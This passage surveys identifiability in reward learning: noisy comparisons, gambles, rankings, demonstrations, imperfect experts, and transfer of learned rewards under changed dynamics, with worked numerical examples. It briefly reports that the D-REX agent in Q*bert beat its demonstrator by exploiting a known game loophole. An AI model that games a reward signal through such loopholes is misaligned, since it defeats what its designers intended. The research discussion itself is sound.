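The argument for noisy answers depends on the exact form of the noise. If the person picks the worse outcome 10% of the time, however far apart the two outcomes are in value, every percentage for the noisy person in the table becomes 90%, and the learner can infer only the order of the outcomes.

Some pairs may also be harder to judge than others. Suppose the rewards are 0, 2 and 3. The gap between the worst and middle outcomes has half its usual effect on the log-odds because they are hard to compare, while the gap between the middle and best outcomes has twice its usual effect. The person then picks the middle outcome over the worst 73% of the time, the best over the middle 88% of the time, and the best over the worst 95% of the time. Someone with uniform noise and rewards of 0, 1 and 3 would choose at exactly the same rates. A learner that doesn't know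 how difficult each pair is therefore can't tell whether the robot should gamble.

This is also a general problem in economics. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021), in *Time will tell*, state that nobody can infer preferences from noisy choices without assuming something about the distribution of the noise. They show that data on how long people take to choose can replace this assumption if those times satisfy a simple condition.

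Other kinds of judgement can help too. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) lets each response have its own noise level, then proves that pairwise preferences can't identify both the rewards and the noise. For instance, doubling all the rewards and all the noise levels changes no choice probability. The paper adds judgements of whether a single response exceeds each of two fixed thresholds, which set the zero point and the scale.

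Even with the right noise model, the learner needs enough answers to estimate the error rates. Suppose a person judges each of the three pairs once and gets all of them right. The answer about the middle and worst outcomes favours the rewards 0, 2 and 3 by a factor of 1.2, and the answer about the best and middle outcomes favours 0, 1 and 3 by the same factor. These factors cancel, so the answers give the learner no evidence for one set of rewards over the other. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) notes that real language-model datasets usually contain just one comparison of any two responses. A reward model can pool similar pairs to estimate an error rate, but the estimate also depends on which pairs the model treats as similar.

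Large reward gaps are hard to measure even when the learner knows the noise level. With $\beta = 1$, a person makes a mistake about once in 22,000 comparisons if the gap is 10, and far less often if it is 20. A thousand answers would probably look the same in both cases. The learner can add up smaller gaps between intermediate outcomes, but such outcomes may not exist. Whitfill and Slocum compare fixing an obvious spelling error with replacing dangerous medical advice. People would choose the better response nearly every time in both cases, so the two improvements would look equally important.

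### Asking about gambles

Even people who make no mistakes can reveal the sizes of the gaps between outcomes if they compare gambles instead of single outcomes. Suppose the worst outcome is worth 0 and the best is worth 3. A perfect judge chooses between the middle outcome for certain and a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability $q$ and the worst otherwise. The judge switches to the gamble once $q$ passes 1/3 if the middle outcome is worth 1, or 2/3 if it is worth 2. Ten questions, each halving the remaining range of $q$, locate the switching point to within 0.001.

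Theorem 3.12 applies John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's work on utility to distributions over complete runs. Even perfect comparisons of these distributions leave undetermined the reward's scale, the rewards of unreachable transitions, and the same shaping that noisy comparisons of single runs leave undetermined. None of these affects which policy is best in the environment that produced the runs.

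Knox and colleagues get a similar benefit by having people judge decisions instead of results. In their example, a safe action gives 0, while a risky one gives either a loss of 10 or a win, with equal probability. If the win is 11, the risk is worth taking, so a person who judges decisions prefers even a losing clip of the risky action to a clip of the safe one. If the win is 9, the preference reverses. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited preferences of this kind determine the optimal policies even without noise. But the person has to know which decisions are good, which is less likely in tasks where they have little expertise.

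Choosing between two language models also means choosing between gambles, because nobody knows which prompt will come next. Whitfill and Slocum imagine one model that corrects a medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100, and another that makes improvements worth 0.2 on each of two other prompts. The second model gives the better response on two of the three prompts, but the first is far better overall. They prove that no algorithm using only ordinal comparisons of responses can always choose the best available model.

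They propose asking people how much they would pay to replace one response with another. Five people answered this question for more than 25,000 pairs and reported that it took 6–10% longer than an ordinary comparison. On held-out pairs, a model trained on these payments predicted them with 56% less squared error than a model trained on binary choices. This test favours the first model because it uses the same kind of answer as that model's training data, but the result suggests that the payments contain information missing from the choices. The payments were hypothetical, and the guarantee that this method finds the best model assumes that value is proportional to money.

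### Rankings and demonstrations compared

*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) gives theoretical reasons to prefer rankings to demonstrations. A constant reward fits every optimal demonstration, but any strict ranking of equally long runs rules it out. Rankings also give information about the options an optimal expert rejects. If the expert always takes the first of three doors, the demonstrations don't show which of the other two is worse, but a ranking of all three does.

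Brown and colleagues also prove that a complete ranking of policies leaves no more ambiguity than knowing the optimal policy does, because the ranking already shows which policy is optimal. But this compares a ranking of every policy with knowledge of only one, so the amounts of data are unequal. Policies are also gambles over runs, and ranking them is more informative than ranking the runs themselves. In the three-outcome task, one demonstration by an optimal expert shows whether to take the gamble, while a perfect ranking of the outcomes doesn't.

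An expert who chose directly among the three outcomes with Boltzmann noise would reveal the reward gaps between them as accurately as a noisy judge would. Perfect rankings can't reveal those gaps as accurately, however many there are.

The same paper also shows that, under simplifying assumptions, each random comparison eliminates about half of the remaining wrong rewards, so seven would remove 99% of them. Brown and colleagues caution that sampling comparisons this way is infeasible in practice. The calculation also counts only the rewards that some ranking could eliminate. The rewards 0, 1, 3 and 0, 2, 3 agree on every ranking, so both would survive any number of comparisons.

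Brown and colleagues' algorithm, D-REX, generates rankings without human judgements. It trains a policy to copy the demonstrations, adds increasing amounts of randomness to the policy's actions, and assumes that noisier behaviour is worse. It then trains a reward model on the resulting rankings. Agents trained on these rewards beat the best demonstration in eight of nine simulated robot and Atari tasks, counting the best of three training runs. In the video game Q\*bert, the agent did so by exploiting a known loophole. The results show that rankings can help an agent surpass its demonstrator, but the extra information came from the assumption about noise, not from additional human judgements.

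### When a second kind of data helps

Two sources are complementary if each can distinguish some pair of rewards that the other can't. Theorem 4.1 proves that combining such sources leaves less ambiguity than either source alone, because a reward must fit both kinds of data and each source can rule out rewards that the other allows.

For example, suppose an optimal expert takes the fair gamble between the worst and best of the three outcomes instead of the middle one. This demonstration rules out the rewards 0, 2 and 3, which perfect rankings allow. It would also fit a reward that swapped the values of the worst and best outcomes, but the rankings rule that reward out. With both kinds of data, the learner knows the order of the outcomes and that, if the worst is worth 0, the middle one is worth at most half as much as the best. Repeating the same rankings or demonstration would not narrow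 the possible rewards further.

Skalse and colleagues give the example of combining $Q$-values with the returns of complete runs, which together determine the reward of every reachable transition. $Q$-values leave only redistribution over successor states undetermined, while returns rule out redistribution but allow some shaping. To preserve the $Q$-values too, a shaping term would have to average zero over successor states for every action, so $\Phi$ in each state would have to equal $\gamma$ times its average in the next state. Since $\gamma$ is below 1, $\Phi$ would have to be zero everywhere the robot can go.

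Most sources don't complement each other this well. Noisy demonstrations add nothing to unlimited noisy comparisons of complete runs, because all rewards that fit the comparisons predict the same demonstrations. If the two-room robot always starts in A, comparisons also add nothing to unlimited demonstrations, and both sources leave the same rewards possible. Using both could still help when data are scarce, since each reduces sampling error.

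The overlap arises because these sources depend only on total reward over the whole future, where shaping terms cancel. Short clips end before the shaping terms fully cancel, so the two one-step clips could distinguish rewards that demonstrations could not. Skalse and colleagues conclude that most sources appear to have similar ambiguities within one environment, and they suggest collecting data from several environments instead.

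## When a further demonstration or comparison adds no information

Suppose a person is choosing walking routes for a robot and cares only about length and grass. Each route has a penalty equal to its length plus $r$ times its units of grass, and the person never chooses a route with a higher penalty than the alternative. They choose a route of length 2 with 3 units of grass over a route of length 8 with none, so $2 + 3r \le 8$ and $r$ is at most 2. They then choose a route of length 4 with no grass over the route of length 2 with 3 units of grass, so $4 \le 2 + 3r$ and $r$ is at least 2/3.

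Asking either question again would add no information, because the person would give the same answer. Some new questions add none either. If the person prefers the grassy route to a clean one of length 11, then $r$ is at most 3, which the learner already knows. The answer to each question of this kind shows whether $r$ is above or below a ratio, which is the extra length of the clean route divided by the extra grass on the grassy one. If the ratio is outside the range from 2/3 to 2, the learner can predict the answer. A clean route of length 6 gives a ratio of 4/3, the middle of the range, so either answer would halve the range.

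The same reasoning works with more features. Suppose the reward is a sum of features with weights $w$, and $\Phi(\xi)$ is the discounted total of each feature along trajectory $\xi$. An error-free preference for $\xi^+$ over $\xi^-$ then implies

$$w^\top\big(\Phi(\xi^+) - \Phi(\xi^-)\big) \ge 0.$$

The feasible set is the intersection of all these constraints, so new data can only shrink it or leave it unchanged. A new answer adds no information if every $w$ that satisfies the earlier constraints also satisfies the new one.

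An optimal demonstration implies many constraints at once, because the expert passed up many alternatives. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured how fast the set of feasible rewards shrinks in a small grid world with two features and error-free simulated feedback. One demonstration cut the set to a thin wedge, and later ones changed it little. Each comparison adds one constraint, and it took 15 to 20 comparisons to narrow the set about as much. Emergency stops, in which a person halts a run, left a wide wedge even after 20. A stop compares a run only with its own continuation, so repeated stops tend to give similar constraints.

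Most answers to random comparisons can also be uninformative. In a second set of grids, where touching lava had by far the largest penalty, two randomly chosen runs rarely differed in how much lava they touched. Emergency stops worked better than comparisons there because they happened just before a run reached the lava.

### Repeated answers from a noisy person

If the person makes mistakes at a known rate, repetition does help, but only up to a point. Let a unit of length cost $\ell$ and a unit of grass cost $g$, so that $r = g/\ell$, and suppose the person follows the Bradley-Terry model with $\beta = 1$. The log-odds of choosing the grassy route over the one of length 8 are

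$$8\ell - (2\ell + 3g) = 6\ell - 3g.$$

With true costs of $\ell = 0.5$ and $g = 0.45$, $6\ell - 3g$ is 1.65, and the person picks the grassy route 84% of the time. From unlimited repetitions of this choice, the learner would find out only that $6\ell - 3g = 1.65$. Costs of 0.275 for length and 0 for grass fit equally well, as do costs of 2 and 3.45. The ratio $r$ could be anything from 0 to just under 2, almost the same range as from a single error-free choice.

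On the other question, the person picks the clean route of length 4 over the grassy one 59% of the time, which gives $3g - 2\ell = 0.35$. Only the true costs satisfy both equations. Ten thousand answers would therefore give a good estimate of $r$ if they were split between the two questions, but not if they were all to the same one.

### Correct data that make the estimate worse

In the example of the person who never makes a mistake, suppose the true $r$ is 0.9 and the learner assumes that grass is never a benefit. The first choice leaves a range from 0 to 2, so a learner that takes the midpoint estimates 1, an error of 0.1. The second choice narrows the range to between 2/3 and 2, which moves the midpoint to 1.33 and raises the error to 0.43. Both choices were correct, but the second made the estimate worse.

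This can change what the robot does. If the robot can either cross one unit of grass or walk 1.2 units further, it should cross the grass. It would do so with the first estimate, but with the second it would take the detour.

The second question was still worth asking because it reduced the largest possible error from 1 to 0.67. If all values of $r$ between 0 and 2 are equally likely beforehand, the question makes the estimate worse for a quarter of them, including $r = 0.9$, but cuts the average squared error from 0.33 to 0.11. A learner can also keep the whole range of possible values and look for routes that are acceptable throughout it.

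### Adding imperfect demonstrators

Real demonstrators are rarely optimal. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) gives each demonstrator a declared bound $\epsilon$ on how much return they lose compared with the best policy. A reward is feasible if, under that reward, every demonstrator's loss is within their bound. Each new demonstrator adds a constraint, so the set of feasible rewards never grows.

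Let $\mathcal{R}$ be the current feasible set, and write $\mathrm{SubOpt}(R, d')$ for the return that a new demonstrator $d'$ loses if the reward is $R$. If the declared bounds are correct, the set strictly shrinks exactly when

$$\epsilon' < \max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} \mathrm{SubOpt}(R, d').$$

To check whether a new demonstration adds information, the learner searches the feasible set for the reward under which the new demonstrator loses the most. If that loss is within the bound, the new constraint eliminates nothing; otherwise, it eliminates at least that reward.

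In the route example, the first choice left $r$ between 0 and 2. Someone who then takes the clean route of length 4 instead of the grassy one loses at most 2, when $r = 0$, because they walk 2 units further for no benefit. If the learner knows that this person is optimal, their choice raises the lower limit on $r$ to 2/3. If the person might lose up to 1, the choice raises the limit only to 1/3, and if they might lose up to 2, it has no effect. Someone who repeats the first choice loses nothing at any $r$ up to 2, so their choice has no effect even if they are optimal.

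If the bounds are wrong, the learner can eliminate the true value of $r$. Suppose $r$ is really 0.5 and a demonstrator declared to be optimal takes the clean route, losing 0.5. The learner then concludes that $r$ is at least 2/3, which rules out 0.5.

Kim and colleagues also give a simpler test, which is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose earlier demonstrators used $n$ different state-action pairs, and the new one spends a share $\alpha$ of their (discounted) time on other pairs. The set shrinks if $\epsilon' < \alpha/n$. The proof uses a reward that assigns $1/n$ to every pair already used and zero to all others. Under this reward, all the earlier demonstrators are optimal, but the new one falls short of optimal by $\alpha/n$. With 50 pairs and 20% of the time spent elsewhere, the test requires the bound $\epsilon'$ to be below 0.004. Rewards in this framework sum to 1 over all states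 and actions, so this requirement is less strict than it looks.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) had already shown that imperfect demonstrators can greatly reduce ambiguity when the learner also sees an optimal one. Most of Kim and colleagues' experiments use only imperfect demonstrators. In a 20-by-20 grid with 20 teleporting portals, each demonstrator knew how to use one portal, so each new demonstrator had different knowledge but performed no better than the others. The learner picked the feasible reward under which the demonstrators most outperformed a poor baseline policy. The amount that the truly optimal policy appeared to lose under the learned reward fell from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with twenty.

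Given the same demonstrations, maximum-entropy IRL barely improved, from 0.564 to 0.550. It fits one reward to the pooled behaviour, most of which ignored most of the portals. New data can therefore contain information that a particular algorithm fails to use.

Pooling can even make useless data harmful. Suppose one demonstrator takes the better of two actions 90% of the time, and nine others always take the worse one. If the bounds on the nine are loose enough to allow any behavior, their demonstrations rule out no reward functions. But the better action makes up only 9% of the pooled data, so a maximum-entropy fit that treats all ten as equally reliable ranks it as worse. Kim and colleagues prove that giving the bad demonstrators a lower fixed reliability doesn't solve the problem, because enough of them will still outweigh the good one. The feasible-set method avoids this only because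 someone supplies the bounds. If the bounds are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest tuning them like any other setting, which is a much weaker basis for a guarantee.

### Features that the data never exercise

Suppose the person also dislikes mud, but none of the routes has any. Every comparison then multiplies the weight on mud by zero, so any weight fits the comparisons equally well. The same happens if every route crosses exactly one unit of mud, because the learner subtracts one route's mud from the other's and gets zero.

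Larian and colleagues prove the general version. If a direction $u$ in weight space is perpendicular to every difference $\Phi(\xi) - \Phi(\xi')$ between trajectories possible in an environment, then $w$ and $w + cu$ imply the same answer to every question there, for any $c$. Even unlimited feedback cannot distinguish them. The wrong weights can then fail in a second environment where trajectories do differ along $u$. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the learner therefore chooses new dynamics under which to ask for demonstrations.

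### Indifference or inattention

A feature can vary widely across demonstrations and still get no useful supervision. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes someone guiding a robot arm as it carries coffee across a table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright, and the arm passes a laptop at varying distances. The person may not care about the laptop, or may care but have had too much else to think about.

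The usual noisy model has one $\beta$ for the whole demonstration. Merker and colleagues give each feature its own, which measures how much attention the person paid to it:

$$P(\xi \mid w, \beta) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i \beta_i\, w_i\, \Phi_i(\xi)\Big).$$

Only the product $\beta_i w_i$ affects behaviour. If the product is zero, the person may be indifferent ($w_i = 0$) or inattentive ($\beta_i = 0$), and more demonstrations given in the same way can't show which.

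Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying looks for features that vary more across demonstrations than they would if the person were controlling them. It compares this variation with that of simulated demonstrators who either pursue or ignore each feature, and uses a language model to discard features that are probably irrelevant to the task. The robot then names the doubtful feature and asks for demonstrations that focus on it. When fitting the reward, the learner assumes the person paid little attention to that feature in the original demonstrations and close attention to it in the new ones, and the reverse for the other features.

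The variance test doesn't work if the laptop is always equally far from every possible path, because its distance won't vary whether or not the person cares about it.

In simulation, a demonstrator gave 10 demonstrations that ignored one or two of four relevant features, then up to five more on request. The learner generally recovered the reward faster with targeted requests than with requests about random features, but the gain depended on which feature the demonstrator had ignored. Ignoring height above the table did little harm, because paths that were good on the other three features tended to be good on height too.

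Merker and colleagues then tested the requests on 12 people with a real robot arm. Each person gave three new demonstrations per task under each of three conditions, and the learner added them to a fixed initial set. The figures are changes in the true reward of the trajectories that the learned reward ranked highest, as a fraction of the range of true rewards.

| What the person got before demonstrating | Change in normalised reward |
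|---|---|
| A request for demonstrations only | −0.018 |
| A run showing the robot's current behaviour | −0.016 |
| The name of the feature the robot was uncertain about | +0.021 |

Extra demonstrations without an explanation made the learned reward slightly worse. The evidence that explanations led people to give better demonstrations is weak. When the learner gave all features equal attention weights, the explained demonstrations also made the reward worse, by 0.017. When it applied the special weights in all three conditions, the differences between conditions were no longer statistically significant. Much of the benefit therefore came from the special weights. An explanation justifies using those weights because it shows what the person was attending to, which is otherwise unknown.

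The explanations led people to control the other features more loosely, consistent with the assumption behind the weights. But participants interpreted the request differently. Some showed a safe working distance from the laptop, while others kept as far from it as they could. The experimenters also told participants to care about all four features and always named the right one. The original question therefore remains partly open, because the study did not test the detection step or whether the method recognises real indifference. A follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), uses the same kind of diagnosis to choose comparisons instead of asking for more demonstrations.

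### How few demonstrations can be enough

If most data are redundant, a small, well-chosen set should be about as informative as a large one. *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2018) studies how few demonstrations a teacher who already knows the true reward needs to provide.

One example is a grid of two rows and three columns. The run ends in the top-left corner, the cell to its right is grey, and the others are white. An expert who starts in the top-right corner walks around the grey cell, which takes two extra steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, this detour implies that the penalty for a grey cell is at least 2.539 times the penalty for a white one. The learner can infer as much from this single demonstration as from the expert's full policy. From a demonstration that starts in a less useful cell, the learner can infer only that neither colour has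 a positive reward and that grey is no better than white. Repeating that demonstration, however often, would not reveal the factor of 2.539.

Brown and Niekum's algorithm lists the constraints that the expert's policy implies and removes those that follow from the others. It then repeatedly picks the demonstration that covers the most remaining constraints. They tested it on 20 random 9-by-9 grids with eight features, where each demonstration was a single action in a single state.

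| How the demonstrations were chosen | Average number | States where the learner acts wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| To cover the constraints, without redundant ones | 17.2 | 0.67% |
| To cover the constraints, including redundant ones | 66.7 | 0.62% |
| At random | 17.7 | 10.1% |

About 50 extra demonstrations made almost no difference, and Brown and Niekum attribute the small improvement to randomness in the fitting. Choosing a similar number of demonstrations at random left about 15 times as many errors. The test only measures whether the learner acts correctly in the same grid, so it doesn't show that the learner found the true reward.

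A learner that chooses its own questions can't run this algorithm, because it doesn't know the expert's policy. But the algorithm can be used to measure how close other strategies come to the best possible questions. In 100 random grids, asking about the state where the expert's action was most uncertain ended up no better than asking at random. Asking where the learner's current choice risked the largest loss came close to the teacher's sequence.

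The learner can also get more from the same demonstration if it assumes that the teacher chose it to be informative. Brown and Niekum illustrate this with a row of white, orange and black cells. Their demonstration is compatible with a preference for black over both other colours. But a good teacher with that preference would have started at the left end and walked to the right end, so the learner infers that orange and black are equally good. That inference has no basis if the person wasn't trying to teach anything.

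## Using the learned reward in a changed environment

The ambiguity in the two-room example does no harm in the house where the expert gave the demonstrations. Suppose the robot then moves to a second house that is the same except that the door from A to B sticks, so "go" in room A leaves the robot in A. The person still wants the robot to spend its time in B. If the robot starts in B, it only has to stay there to get a true return of 10.

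In the second house, a robot trained on the shaped reward leaves B. That reward is a table over states and actions, and it gives 9 for choosing "go" in A because "go" led to B in the first house. In the second house, "go" only pushes a door that never opens, so the robot can collect 9 on every step, for a return of 9/(1 − 0.9) = 90. Leaving B to do this gives a shaped return of −9 + 0.9 × 90 = 72, compared with 0 for staying. The robot earns a true reward of 1 for its last step in B and nothing afterwards, so its true return falls from 10 to 1. More demonstrations in the first house wouldn't have helped, because they are equally probable under the true reward and the shaped one.

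Even if the door sticks on only one push in five, the robot still leaves B whenever it gets there, and its true return is about 4.8. It stays in B only if the door sticks on fewer than one push in nine.

### Why shaping can fail under new dynamics

Potential shaping adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to a reward. Cao and colleagues recall the classic result that this leaves the optimal policies unchanged under any dynamics. The result holds in the second house too, provided that the reward can depend on the next state $s'$. The shaping term for "go" in A is then 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 if the robot reaches B, but 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 if it stays in A. The robot earns nothing by pushing the stuck door and still loses 9 by leaving B, so it stays in B.

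A table over states and actions has no entry for the next state. It can only hold the average shaping term under the old dynamics, $\tau_{\text{old}}$. Under new dynamics $\tau_{\text{new}}$, each action therefore carries a leftover bonus of

$$\gamma\Big(\mathbb{E}_{S'\sim\tau_{\text{old}}(s,a)}[\Phi(S')] - \mathbb{E}_{S'\sim\tau_{\text{new}}(s,a)}[\Phi(S')]\Big).$$

For the stuck door, this is 0.9 × (10 − 0) = 9. For a door that fails with probability $p$, it is $9p$ per push. The robot gives up a true reward of 1 for each step it spends in A, so pushing looks better than staying in B once $9p$ exceeds 1, which gives the threshold of one in nine.

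Letting the reward depend on the next state doesn't solve the problem by itself. In the first house, "go" in A never left the robot in A, so the demonstrations don't constrain the reward for that transition. The learner assigns it 0 if it returns the true reward plus an exact shaping term, but −50 or 900 would fit the demonstrations equally well. Comparisons of one-step clips could distinguish the true reward from the shaped one, but they don't constrain this transition's reward either, because the door in the first house always opens and no clip recorded there can show a failed push.

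Skalse and colleagues prove in Theorem 4.2 that the expert's behaviour under the old dynamics leaves the learned reward effectively unconstrained for actions whose outcomes have changed. For any true reward, any old and new dynamics, and any table of numbers $L(s,a)$, some reward fits that behaviour as well as the true reward does, yet averages exactly $L(s,a)$ under the new dynamics for every such action.

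The proof uses two linear equations per action. Say the door used to open 90% of the time and now opens 80% of the time, and the true reward for pushing it is 0. Let $x$ be the learned reward for a successful push and $y$ the learned reward for a failed one. Fitting the old behaviour requires $0.9x + 0.1y = 0$. Making a push look worth 100 in the new house requires $0.8x + 0.2y = 100$. Both equations hold if $x = -100$ and $y = 900$. Equations from two different probability distributions always have a common solution, so this works for any change in the dynamics and any target value.

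But a slight change in the environment does much damage only if the learned rewards are large. If the door now opened 89% of the time, the learned rewards would have to be −1,000 and 9,000 to make a push look worth 100. Capping the size of the learned rewards therefore limits the damage from slight changes, but the theorem assumes no cap.

The theorem applies to any data that depend on the reward only through $Q$-values, which includes optimal, Boltzmann-rational and maximum-causal-entropy demonstrations. It also requires a reward that can vary with the next state, because a reward that depends only on state and action cannot be redistributed among next states. But Skalse and colleagues note that in a deterministic environment such a reward can still include any shaping term, because the action determines the next state. Restricting the reward to state and action prevents the failure in the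 theorem but not the one in the stuck-door example.

### Demonstrations from a second environment

The obvious remedy is to watch the expert in the second house as well. An expert in A who has the true reward gains nothing from pushing the stuck door, so if they are Boltzmann-rational with $\beta = 1$, they push half the time and wait half the time. An expert with the shaped reward would wait only about once in 8,100 steps. A single step of waiting is therefore about 4,000 times as probable under the true reward, which makes it strong evidence between two rewards that unlimited demonstrations in the first house could not distinguish.

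Cao and colleagues give a general condition for this to work with maximum-causal-entropy experts. Each environment hides its own family of shaping terms. A change to the reward stays hidden in both environments only if it belongs to both families, which means that some functions $\Phi$ and $\Psi$ of the state satisfy

$$\Phi(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau}[\Phi(S')] = \Psi(s) - \tilde\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde\tau}[\Psi(S')] \quad \text{for all } s, a,$$

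where $\tilde\tau$ and $\tilde\gamma$ are the dynamics and discount factor of the second environment. If only constant functions satisfy this, the two policies together determine the reward up to a constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) puts the condition in terms of shaping: if non-trivial potentials produce the same shaped reward in both environments, the reward remains ambiguous. The two houses pass the test. The equation for waiting in A forces $\Phi(A) = \Psi(A)$, and the equation for pushing the door then forces $\Phi(B) = \Phi(A)$.

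Even if the dynamics stay the same, changing the expert's discount factor can make the true and shaped rewards lead to different behavior. With a discount factor of 0.5 instead of 0.9, going from A to B is better than waiting by 0.5 under the true reward and by 4.5 under the shaped one. A Boltzmann-rational expert with $\beta = 1$ would go 62% of the time under the true reward and 98.9% of the time under the shaped one.

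A known deadline can have the same effect. On the last step before a task ends, the expert's choice in A depends only on the immediate rewards for going and waiting. One step earlier, it also depends on how much better B is than A as a place to spend the last step. Cao and colleagues prove that in some deterministic environments, a long enough horizon determines the reward up to a constant. For the two rooms, two steps are enough if the expert starts in A. The result requires a reward that stays the same at every step and a known reward for the final state.

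Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn Cao and colleagues' condition into something a computer can check. They stack the two environments' transition probabilities into one matrix,

$$\begin{pmatrix} I - \gamma_1 T^1_{a_1} & I - \gamma_2 T^2_{a_1} \\ \vdots & \vdots \\ I - \gamma_1 T^1_{a_k} & I - \gamma_2 T^2_{a_k} \end{pmatrix},$$

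where $T^i_a$ holds the transition probabilities for action $a$ in environment $i$. With $n$ states, the experts identify the reward up to a constant exactly when this matrix has rank $2n - 1$. All 100 pairs of random 18-state environments that they generated had the required rank of 35. So did a 100-state grid world whose two versions differed only in how often a move went astray.

Rolland and colleagues prove that the condition fails whenever the state includes a variable that neither the agent's actions nor the rest of the state can influence. For example, if the temperature in every training house depends only on the weather, the expert's choices can't affect it, so observing the expert in more houses won't show whether they like warmth. The courier who has to return to the depot after every delivery is a similar case. Watching the same courier in more cities would not show whether they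 prefer the depot or the customers.

This kind of ambiguity is often harmless. A robot that can't change the temperature doesn't need to learn the right one, although a robot with access to a thermostat does. Rolland and colleagues therefore ask the weaker question of whether every reward that fits the first two experts also produces optimal behaviour in a particular third environment. This holds exactly when an expert in the third environment would add no information about the reward.

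Rolland and colleagues tested this in a windy grid world, where a randomly drawn wind pushed the agent one extra cell at each step. The reward never became fully identifiable. Four experts, each adapted to a different distribution of winds, revealed as much about it as any number could, and a policy trained on the recovered reward was still optimal under a new distribution. In an economic model of a firm's investment decisions, the matrix had a rank of 552 instead of the required 799, because productivity shocks were outside the firm's control. More experts could not supply the missing information, but two environments identified the reward exactly once it was assumed to be a weighted sum of three known quantities (sales, existing capital and new investment).

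### Environments that differ too little

These results assume that the learner knows each expert's policy exactly. Cao and colleagues warned that when the policies are estimated, the equations must also be well conditioned, or small errors in the estimates can become large errors in the reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that a pair of environments can pass the rank test and still fail badly.

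Their example also has two rooms, with a true reward of 1 in B and 0 in A. In the first environment, the agent lands in A with probability 75%, whatever it does. In the second, it lands in A with probability 25%, except that one action in A raises this probability by $\delta$. The rank condition holds for any $\delta$ above zero. But when $\delta$ is small, both experts are also nearly optimal for the opposite of the true reward. Learning this opposite reward leads to a much lower true return in a third environment, where A always leads to B and the agent in B can choose to stay or leave. An agent that maximises the opposite reward leaves B at every opportunity, so its true return starting from B is 5.3 instead of 10.

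More demonstrations would eventually distinguish the true reward from its opposite, but the number needed can be very large. With $\delta = 0.01$, a typical noisy expert chooses the informative action in A about 49.8% of the time under the true reward and 50.2% under its opposite. Telling these apart takes on the order of 50,000 observed choices. With $\delta = 0.001$, it takes about 5 million.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no rank test with an angle. The shaping terms of each environment form a flat subspace in the space of all rewards. Any two such subspaces share the constant rewards, so the smallest angle between them is always zero. The next one, $\theta_2$, measures how close a change that is invisible in one environment comes to being invisible in the other. If both experts are within $\hat\varepsilon$ of optimal under the learned reward, then in any new environment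 the agent loses at most

$$\varepsilon = \frac{\hat\varepsilon}{\eta\,\sigma\,\sin^2(\theta_2/2)},$$

where $\eta$ and $\sigma$ are constants that depend on the form of the expert's randomness, the size of the rewards and the environment. When the angle is small, halving it makes the bound about four times as large.

The constants make the guarantee very weak in practice. For the usual entropy-regularised expert with two actions, a discount factor of 0.9, rewards of at most 1 and an entropy weight of 1, the product of just two factors in the bound is about 2 trillion. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants tend to be large and describe the worst case. Their experiment supports the role of the angle better than it supports the size of the constants. Two experts acted in a grid world, each with wind from a different direction, and the learner received between 1,000 and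 1 million demonstrations. Stronger wind widened the angle. The learned reward was then closer to the true one and transferred better, both to a third wind direction and to a windless grid with the controls swapped around.

With only one expert, transfer to similar environments can still be guaranteed, with a bound that is the larger of two terms. The first depends on how well the learned reward explains the expert's behavior, and good data can shrink it. The second depends on the largest angle between the old and new environments and on how far apart the candidate rewards can be, so no amount of data from the old environment affects it.

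### The error that more demonstrations cannot reduce

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate these two kinds of error for a learner with several training environments. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features with unknown weights $\theta$, and that the expert is entropy-regularised with a known amount of randomness. Let $V^\star_P(\theta)$ be the highest value the expert can achieve under dynamics $P$, including the bonus for randomising. The information that a demonstration under $P$ provides is the matrix of second derivatives

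$$\mathcal{H}_P(\theta) = \nabla^2_\theta V^\star_P(\theta).$$

The curvature $v^\top \mathcal{H}_P(\theta)\, v$ measures how sensitive the expert's behaviour is to a change in the reward weights along the direction $v$.

A single choice between two actions shows how this works. If their rewards are $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, and the expert picks the first with probability $p$, then $V^\star = \log(e^{\theta_1} + e^{\theta_2})$ and

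$$\mathcal{H} = p(1-p)\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Raising one reward and lowering the other by the same amount gives a curvature of $4p(1-p)$. This is 1 if the expert picks each action half the time, but only 0.04 if they pick the first action 99% of the time, so the learner would then need about 25 times as many demonstrations for the same precision. Raising both rewards together gives a curvature of zero because it never changes the choice. Information adds up over demonstrations, so the total for this change stays at zero however many demonstrations the learner sees.

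In larger environments, zero-curvature directions come from potential shaping and from rewards in states that the expert can't reach. A direction can have zero curvature in one environment and not in another, which is why varied environments help. After $N$ trajectories in total, Villin and colleagues bound the loss under any dynamics $P$. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the bound is

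$$\frac{c\,D}{N} + B^2\, g(P).$$

The first term falls in proportion to the number of trajectories, $N$. In it, $D$ is the number of independent directions that the training environments can together reveal, and $c$ reflects how noisy the demonstrations are. The second term doesn't contain $N$. In that term, $B$ limits the size of the weights, and $g(P)$ measures how strongly good behaviour under $P$ depends on directions that no training environment reveals. If there are no such directions, the second term is zero. Otherwise, only a different set of training environments can reduce it.

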